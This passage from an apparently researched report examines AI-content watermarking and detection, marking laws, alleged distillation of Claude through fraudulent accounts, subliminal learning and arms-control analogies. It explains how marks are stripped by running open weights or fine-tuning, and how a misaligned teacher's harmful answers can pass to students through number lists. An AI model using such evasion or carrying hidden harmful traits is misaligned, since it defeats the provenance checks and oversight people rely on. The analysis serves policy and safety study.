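Suppose that a detector recognises 80 per cent of AI articles, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, and flags 14,000 articles out of 100,000. The formula gives an AI share of 12 per cent. About 4,400 of the 14,000 flagged articles have human authors, so a flag is a very poor basis for accusing anyone. The errors matter much less when estimating the total, because researchers can correct for them.

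The estimate's accuracy depends on the error rates, which can change when a new model appears or when researchers apply a detector to an unfamiliar kind of writing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues avoided detectors in a 2025 study in *Science Advances*. They analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, and used the years before ChatGPT to predict how often each word would appear in 2024. Some words, such as "delves" and "underscores", appeared far more often than predicted.

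If researchers expect a fraction q of abstracts to contain at least one word from a list of words that language models favour, but a fraction p do, then AI has probably altered at least p − q of the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues used this method to estimate that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The true share was probably higher, because the method misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the words. Some of the excess might come from people picking up the words themselves, but the change was very abrupt, and larger than the Covid pandemic's effect on scientific vocabulary.

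The figure is now two years old, and use of AI has grown a lot since. The method may also have become less sensitive, as authors learn to delete the best-known giveaways and newer models favour different words.

### Marking in practice

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. By October 2025, Google had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames across its own services, according to Gowal and colleagues. A year later, Google reported more than 180 billion pieces of content (gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026)). The later total seems to include content from partner companies, so it doesn't show that Google's own use grew eighteenfold.

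SynthID-Image adds its signal after a generator has finished the image. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the image, and a second, the decoder, detects them. The generator doesn't have to change, so other companies can adopt the system easily. The signal can also carry a payload, extra bits that could distinguish one model or customer from another, and twenty bits would be enough for about a million of them.

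Google's researchers compared SynthID-O, a version for partners, with rival watermarks. They set every detector to wrongly flag one unmarked image in 1,000, altered the marked images in ordinary ways, such as compressing them, and counted how many marks each detector missed. SynthID-O missed the fewest, and human raters also found the fewest visible flaws in its images. An independent test would be useful, particularly one that included deliberate attacks.

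A decoder that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unmarked images would produce a million false matches in a scan of a billion. Searches of large model repositories have a similar problem. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of the content people share online. A service on that scale would need a much stricter threshold, which would make it miss more marked images.

#### Adoption across companies

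Until recently, someone with a suspicious image had to try each company's detector separately. In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check an image, video or audio file for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google also names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as a partner (Massin, July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Some platforms read the marks automatically. YouTube adds an AI label when it finds a SynthID watermark or C2PA metadata, according to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026).

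A positive result from the detector is strong evidence that a file is AI-generated, but a negative result is not strong evidence against it, because the file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID or may have lost its mark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, stresses that a clean scan can't prove a file is human-made. Rijo also reports that Google bars bulk queries. This makes it harder for attackers to study the detector, but also prevents the public from using the site to survey large collections of images.

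Text watermarking has lagged behind. The public site doesn't check text, and in October 2026 OpenAI was still preparing to add an invisible mark to ChatGPT's text in the European Union, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). Companies have some reason to hesitate, because text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks and customers who would rather not reveal that they used AI may move to a competitor.

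#### Why open weights escape

People who run open-weight models themselves can avoid all of these marks. SynthID-Image marks the finished picture, and the standard text watermark is part of the program that chooses tokens. Neither is in the weights, so anyone who runs the model with different software gets unmarked output. A developer can try to train a mark into the weights, but fine-tuning and other common alterations can remove it, as the previous section explained.

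Another problem with signed metadata is that software needs a private key on a user's computer to sign files there, and a user who got hold of the key could sign anything. Bontcheva and colleagues allow for this in the Code by relaxing the rules on protecting keys when a system runs locally.

Marking could therefore become nearly universal among hosted models and still miss the people who most want to deceive, though it would at least deny them the most capable and convenient tools. But Germani and Spitale warn that marking could make unmarked fakes more convincing than they are now, because people used to seeing AI labels may assume that anything without one is real.

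### Marking law in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, and to make this output detectable as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label published text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

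The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, turns the marking duty into specific measures. For most images, audio and video, a provider should use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text that can't carry metadata needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The drafters concede that the mark may be unreliable in texts not much longer than that, as the earlier calculation suggests. Providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and the police, which should prevent some false accusations. Other detectors must be free for the public in most cases.

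Providers must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by running a shared service or adding a readable signpost to each file that shows which detector to use (Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026)). Companies will at first test their marks by their own methods because no benchmarks have been agreed yet, so a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a mark is good enough.

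Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with Article 50. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, were not on the list. They may still mark the output of their own chatbots, as Chinese law requires.

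#### The gap for open-weight models

The Act treats a model differently from a system, which is a usable product such as a chatbot or an image-making app. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that the marking duty covers open-source systems but not models or other components that developers release on their own. A developer who publishes only an image model's weights therefore doesn't have to mark the pictures it generates, but a company that builds a service on those weights does.

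The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, as JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reported. The final Code only encourages developers to add model-level watermarks. It also asks providers to forbid users from removing metadata, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. Weakening the provision on marks was sensible in one respect, because a mandatory mark that ordinary fine-tuning can erase would have burdened developers while giving investigators little to rely on. But a company building on open weights may now have to add its own watermark, which a small firm could find difficult.

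The Act exempts personal use from the duty to label deepfakes, and the Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. A deepfake made with a ready-made app should still carry a hidden mark, since the app's provider has to add it. But if someone runs bare weights with their own software, the authorities may be unable to hold anyone responsible for the missing mark. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, still apply to what the person does with the deepfake.

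### China and California

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, give platforms a larger role. Providers must put a hidden record in the metadata of generated files and, in many cases, add a visible label. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. When someone uploads a file, the platform must check for the hidden record and, if it finds one, label the post as AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares that AI was involved, it labels the post as "possibly" AI-generated. If it only detects signs of AI, it labels the post as "suspected". This is a reasonable way to use unreliable detectors, because it warns viewers without treating a detector's result as proof.

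Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a file to a person. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels. But a person who runs an open-weight model privately may never add a label, so platforms have to rely on detectors or the uploader's honesty.

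California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must offer a free detection tool and embed in each file a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The impossibility theorems make that qualification necessary. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

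The Act also applies to companies that license a system from a provider. The contract must require them to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

This could work well for a commercial licence with a known customer, but it suits open-weight releases poorly. The usual open licences can't be revoked at will, as with WizardLM-2, and the developer rarely finds out what licensees have changed. Even a valid revocation would only make further use unlawful, which might be enough to deter an established company. Developers could add a revocation clause to future licences, but many users would then stop considering the models open source.

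From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly offering a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. A large host could comply in part by removing models it knows are unmarked. But weights alone don't add a disclosure unless the developer has trained one into them, so it isn't obvious how a host should judge a repository that contains only weights. The word "knowingly" may also discourage hosts from closely checking the millions of models they hold.

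## Can a model's abilities be contained once its answers are out?

A watermark may help trace a single picture or essay, but a rival can still copy part of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This works even if the original model's weights never leave the company's servers. Limits on access can slow the copying, but they can't recover answers that have already been saved. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability can be copied this way.

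### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them token by token. The student learns reusable patterns, such as how to split a maths problem into steps, so it also improves on problems that weren't among the prompts.

The original distillation method, published by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, trained a student model to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't do this with a hosted model, because the provider doesn't reveal those probabilities. Outsiders train on the model's text alone. The most useful text is often the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, which several providers now hide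 or summarise.

DeepSeek showed publicly how well this can work when it distilled its own R1 model into smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The distilled models scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion weights, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. The Qwen models had some mathematical ability before distillation, so not all of their skill came from R1. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to distil it.

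A student model can gain the teacher's skills without its safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a student towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects, probably because general reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a provider can't fully contain a dangerous ability by refusing questions about it.

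### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American labs, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to Mahmood's congressional testimony.

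Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), using more than 25,000 accounts (Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

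| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
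| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

These totals are a rough guide to how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own, saving at least some of them for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

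Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies of distillation, including StepFun, which Anthropic hadn't named, and call it the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. But some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither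 could have helped train the original R1, though they may have contributed to later versions of V3.

#### The replies

The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology by distilling models including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

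Xian's reply left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before its shutdown, but that hardly changes the argument. Moonshot can't have built K3 entirely on Fable's answers. It could still have used some of them late in training, and the dates don't rebut the claim that it distilled older Claude models.

The public evidence for the older models is also better. The agencies say Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data for K3, but Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The report says the campaigns Anthropic detected targeted Opus, an older line of Claude models.

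China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The second point supports a charge of double standards, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false.

### How much distillation explains

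Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM Report on model downloads, analyzed Anthropic's February figures on distillation in Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training. He concluded that the two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully, but that distillation wasn't a crucial factor in what Chinese labs could do.

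Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, natolambert describes distillation, or training on a teacher model's answers, as the start of a long process and expects its importance to keep falling. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation is useful but doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much without it.

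Epoch AI thinks distillation matters somewhat more. It guesses that a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power could use distillation to narrow the gap several times over, but not close it. The evidence is patchy, and the savings depend heavily on the skill being measured. Distilling R1 cut the computing power needed by a factor of several on a test of graduate-level science, and perhaps by a factor of hundreds on a mathematics test.

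Lambert's first estimate and Epoch AI's estimate predate the September figures. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his earlier total for Moonshot and MiniMax. That makes a small effect less plausible, at least for Alibaba, although more data from the same teacher model usually brings diminishing returns. These figures don't justify the agencies' phrase "critical core". Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without the collected answers.

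### What a provider can still do

A provider can watch distillation while it happens, but it can't see how someone uses a private copy of its weights. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Safeguards sometimes help as well. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers on hacking and gave up after the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A provider can therefore protect its own model, but a rival may still get similar answers elsewhere.

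Limiting access to a model works better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy the abilities of Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public. But limiting access is expensive for a company that makes its money selling answers, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access to other developers.

Banning accounts has less effect. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Uren expects US enforcement to achieve little, because distillation is a by-product of a profitable grey market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising. But in June, the US government decided to keep more than 100 Chinese companies off a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

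### Traces in the student

A provider that misses distillation while it is happening may still find evidence of it in the student model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned models on text from a watermarked teacher and found that the students picked up a weak version of the teacher's preference for certain tokens. With access to a student's weights, they could detect this preference with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

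The test can detect such a weak preference because an investigator can collect as much output from the student as they like. Suppose chance would produce 50 per cent favoured tokens and the student produces 51 per cent. A 200-token answer would then contain about 102 favoured tokens instead of 100, a difference too small to notice. But 50,000 tokens would contain about 25,500 instead of 25,000. The standard deviation is about 112, so z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a result at least this high roughly once in 250,000 times.

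This only works if the teacher's text had a watermark, and a determined developer could avoid the trace. Leyi Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that student models could lose an inherited watermark completely while keeping the skills they had learned. A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the text. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, and anyone who trains a model on web pages may include a chatbot's answers by accident.

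Some Chinese models have produced text identifying themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's answers, which would make the behavior a rare trace of such training that needs no watermark. It is weaker evidence than a statistical test because it gives no false-alarm rate, and a developer can easily train it away.

#### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't mention. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another experiment, number lists written by a model that gave harmful answers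 made some students give harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the two point in similar directions:

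Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompt, even a request for random numbers, doesn't move the student away from the teacher's other traits and will usually move it towards them. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because J is then different for each.

Chinese models trained from scratch probably don't inherit Claude's hidden traits through subliminal learning, though they can still learn skills that are visible in its answers. Subliminal learning is a more serious problem for developers who train one model on the output of a related one, such as another derivative of the same open-weight model. These developers can inspect and filter every example and still pass on a trait they wanted to remove.

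### Is an answer an export?

Export laws already restrict the transfer of some technical knowledge. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that control lists identify items by their technical specifications. The exporter is supposed to know what the item is and who will receive it. A chatbot's provider often knows neither, because the answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it and the customer may be lying about who they are.

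The US directive that led to the shutdown of June 2026 treated access to a model as something the government could license. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as an export.

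The department could reply that distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, makes access equivalent to release. The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive when someone asks a few questions, but less so when a company collects 100 million answers to train a competitor. A rule against bulk collection would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all foreign use.

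A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't generally cover such use. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in June. Restrictions could also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow.

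The case for controlling particular answers is stronger. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile guidance design is controlled information whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute and an export-control expert asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built the items, so the test doesn't show whether the information was correct.

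Information that is already public is usually exempt from export controls, but a model may combine public facts into something nobody has published. Just Security argues that the company running a hosted model is probably the exporter, and could be liable even if a user tricked the model. To comply, the company would have to classify each answer, which can take an expert hours, and know the user's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. The company could avoid the problem by blocking every subject on the control lists, but that would also exclude a lot of ordinary engineering.

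A state can fine a company for sending a forbidden answer, but the fine doesn't get the answer back. The reader may remember it or pass it on, and a developer may already have trained a model on it. Deleting the saved text wouldn't remove what that model had learned.

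## Why could nuclear material be tracked, and does AI resemble it?

States have been fairly successful at tracking nuclear technology, which is dual-use (it has both civilian and harmful uses). Since the early 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked the uranium and plutonium of countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these checks.

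That record is partly due to politics, but much of it is due to the material itself. Plutonium is rare and radioactive, and nobody can copy it. A model's weights have none of these properties, though the chips used to train it are a closer match.

### What makes a technology easy to monitor

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They focus on two properties of a technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but an inspector may have to go inside a uranium plant to learn what it is for.

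Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspector learns by accident. Inspectors visiting a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but those visiting a drone factory could learn a lot about the country's army and its companies' trade secrets.

The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
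|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties faced few technical obstacles | Warships: treaties relied on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: repeated talks and no treaty |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have armed themselves with in modern times. They found 24 and split some into periods because their properties changed, which made 29 episodes. They then compared each episode with the treaties and negotiating records. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

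The best evidence comes from cases where the technology changed but the countries negotiating did not. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

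By contrast, the purpose of spacecraft became harder to identify over time. Early satellites had a few obvious uses, but later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe's overall tally is less convincing. Among technologies whose few uses are hard to tell apart, they count both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty as strong support for their theory, so it is hard to see what result in that category would have counted against it.

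In their conclusion, they place AI in the "dead zone", their name for the group that includes anti-satellite weapons, and expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. They predict that military and civilian AI systems will look alike from outside, and that states will refuse to reveal how their systems work because the same technology will be in so many other things. This forecast is plausible but goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that mainly improve or support other weapons, such as microprocessors and cryptography. They describe AI as an enabling technology of that sort.

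The theory is also about treaties between governments, so it applies a little differently to open weights. An inspector learns no secrets from a file that anyone can download, but finding a private copy requires searching somebody's computer, which also holds their letters, business records and other private files. The secrecy problem therefore remains, and it affects millions of people who are not parties to a treaty.

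### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA (2022) explains the method in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Operators divide a nuclear plant into zones and measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. From time to time they also measure everything inside the zone, then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books, and the last is the amount the operators actually find. (Reactors also create and destroy some material, which the accounts allow for.)

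Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and ends the year with 522 kg. According to its records, it should have 530 kg, so 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb. The figure is 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker reports that critics consider these estimates too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight.

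Every measurement has some error, so a gap can appear even when nothing has been stolen. Inspectors compare the gap with its standard deviation, σ. If σ is 2 kg, measurement error alone would produce a gap of 8 kg or more only about once in 30,000 balances, so a gap that large would give inspectors good reason to investigate.

The calculation is much less useful at a large plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and σ is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg would be impossible to notice in the annual balance. If the operators calculated the balance every month, σ would be about 6.7 kg, and measurement error would still produce a gap of 8 kg or more about once in nine months.

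Inspectors therefore don't rely on accounting alone. They also seal containers, install cameras, count items and send random samples to laboratories. Baker reports that they aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, which is small compared with what leading AI companies spend on computing.

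### Why a copied model leaves no gap

Now apply the same formula to a server that holds one model. Nothing arrives during the year, the company ships nothing, and at the end the server still holds one model:

1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that has left a store is missing from the next count. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original file in place, so a count would find nothing missing even if the thief had made a thousand copies.

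A company could monitor what leaves a site instead of accounting for everything inside it. Under two missile treaties, American and Soviet monitors lived beside some of each other's missile factories and checked everything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile. A company could similarly check for unusually large transfers out of a data centre, which would help protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. This would not help once the developer has published the weights, because copies would no longer be confined to sites that could be monitored.

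Nuclear material also leaves particles and emits radiation that inspectors can detect. Inspectors wiped surfaces at three undeclared sites in Iran, analysed the samples, and found particles of man-made uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts would generally accept. A private copy of a model usually sends no signal.

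According to Baker, getting the nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Inspectors can concentrate on the material and largely ignore the knowledge, since someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. The most important difference with AI may be that anyone who downloads a model already has the expensive part.

### Where nuclear tracking has failed

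The original inspection system covered the sites that countries declared, but several countries built others in secret. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities, and the outside world discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. Libya, Syria and Iran also built nuclear facilities that inspectors missed.

After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location. In 2023, Baker knew of no major failure under this system. But hardly any country had tried to cheat while subject to it, so the lack of known failures is limited evidence that it works. Inspectors also depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

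Detecting a weapons programme may not stop it. Early inspections revealed that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Despite years of diplomacy, it later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, the only Iranian facility inspectors had visited since the bombing was the Bushehr power station. They had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the agency was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

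Losing track of Iran's uranium is a serious failure, but inspectors still know roughly how much Iran had when they lost access. Unless Iran has enriched more since, the missing stockpile can't be larger than that. A leaked model can be copied any number of times, so knowing how many copies existed when it leaked doesn't limit how many could exist now.

Most failures of nuclear tracking involved sites that nobody had declared. With open-weight models, nearly every private copy is at an undeclared site.

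### Chemical weapons

The chemical industry is in some ways a better comparison, because chemicals, like AI, are used throughout the civilian economy. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists dangerous chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Countries must declare plants that handle more than certain amounts of these chemicals, and an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects them.

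Vaynman and Volpe say states accepted these inspections partly because chemical weapons play a narrow role in most armies. An inspector at a chemical plant learns little about a country's other forces. Chemical companies had more to lose, and they pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. AI developers would probably do the same. But AI is spreading through armed forces as well as civilian industry, so governments also have a reason to resist, which they mostly lacked with chemicals.

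The treaty also relies on quantities. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons to use them on a battlefield, so inspectors can ignore a laboratory with a few grams and concentrate on large plants. A weapons programme also has to keep buying or making chemicals as it uses them up, whereas a model can be used repeatedly without running out. The model file on a student's laptop can be identical to the one in a military data centre. How much someone can do with it depends on their hardware, so the nearest equivalent of a tonnage limit would be a limit on chips.

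The chemical inspections have also failed at times. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its stocks, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

### Biological weapons

Biological agents resemble model weights more closely than nuclear material does. Producing them is hard to distinguish from harmless work, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. They also multiply. Ten rounds of cell division turn one bacterium into 1,024, so if a thief takes a drop from a flask of bacteria, the laboratory can grow it back. The formula for missing plutonium would therefore be nearly as useless for bacteria as it is for files.

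The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no standing system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly under civilian cover. Daley blames the lack of inspections only partly on the technology. Negotiations over a verification system also broke down over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls. With more political agreement, the treaty might have included some inspections, though they would have been much less conclusive than weighing plutonium.

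Model weights are even easier to spread than microbes, because copying a file takes hardly any of the skill or equipment needed to grow a microbe safely. But many microbes are dangerous in themselves, while most models are useful and only some of their uses are harmful.

#### Checking orders for DNA

Governments and companies have found that the supplier is a useful place to check biology. Researchers often order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. Because this catches suspicious orders before the customer receives the DNA, it doesn't require inspectors to visit every laboratory.

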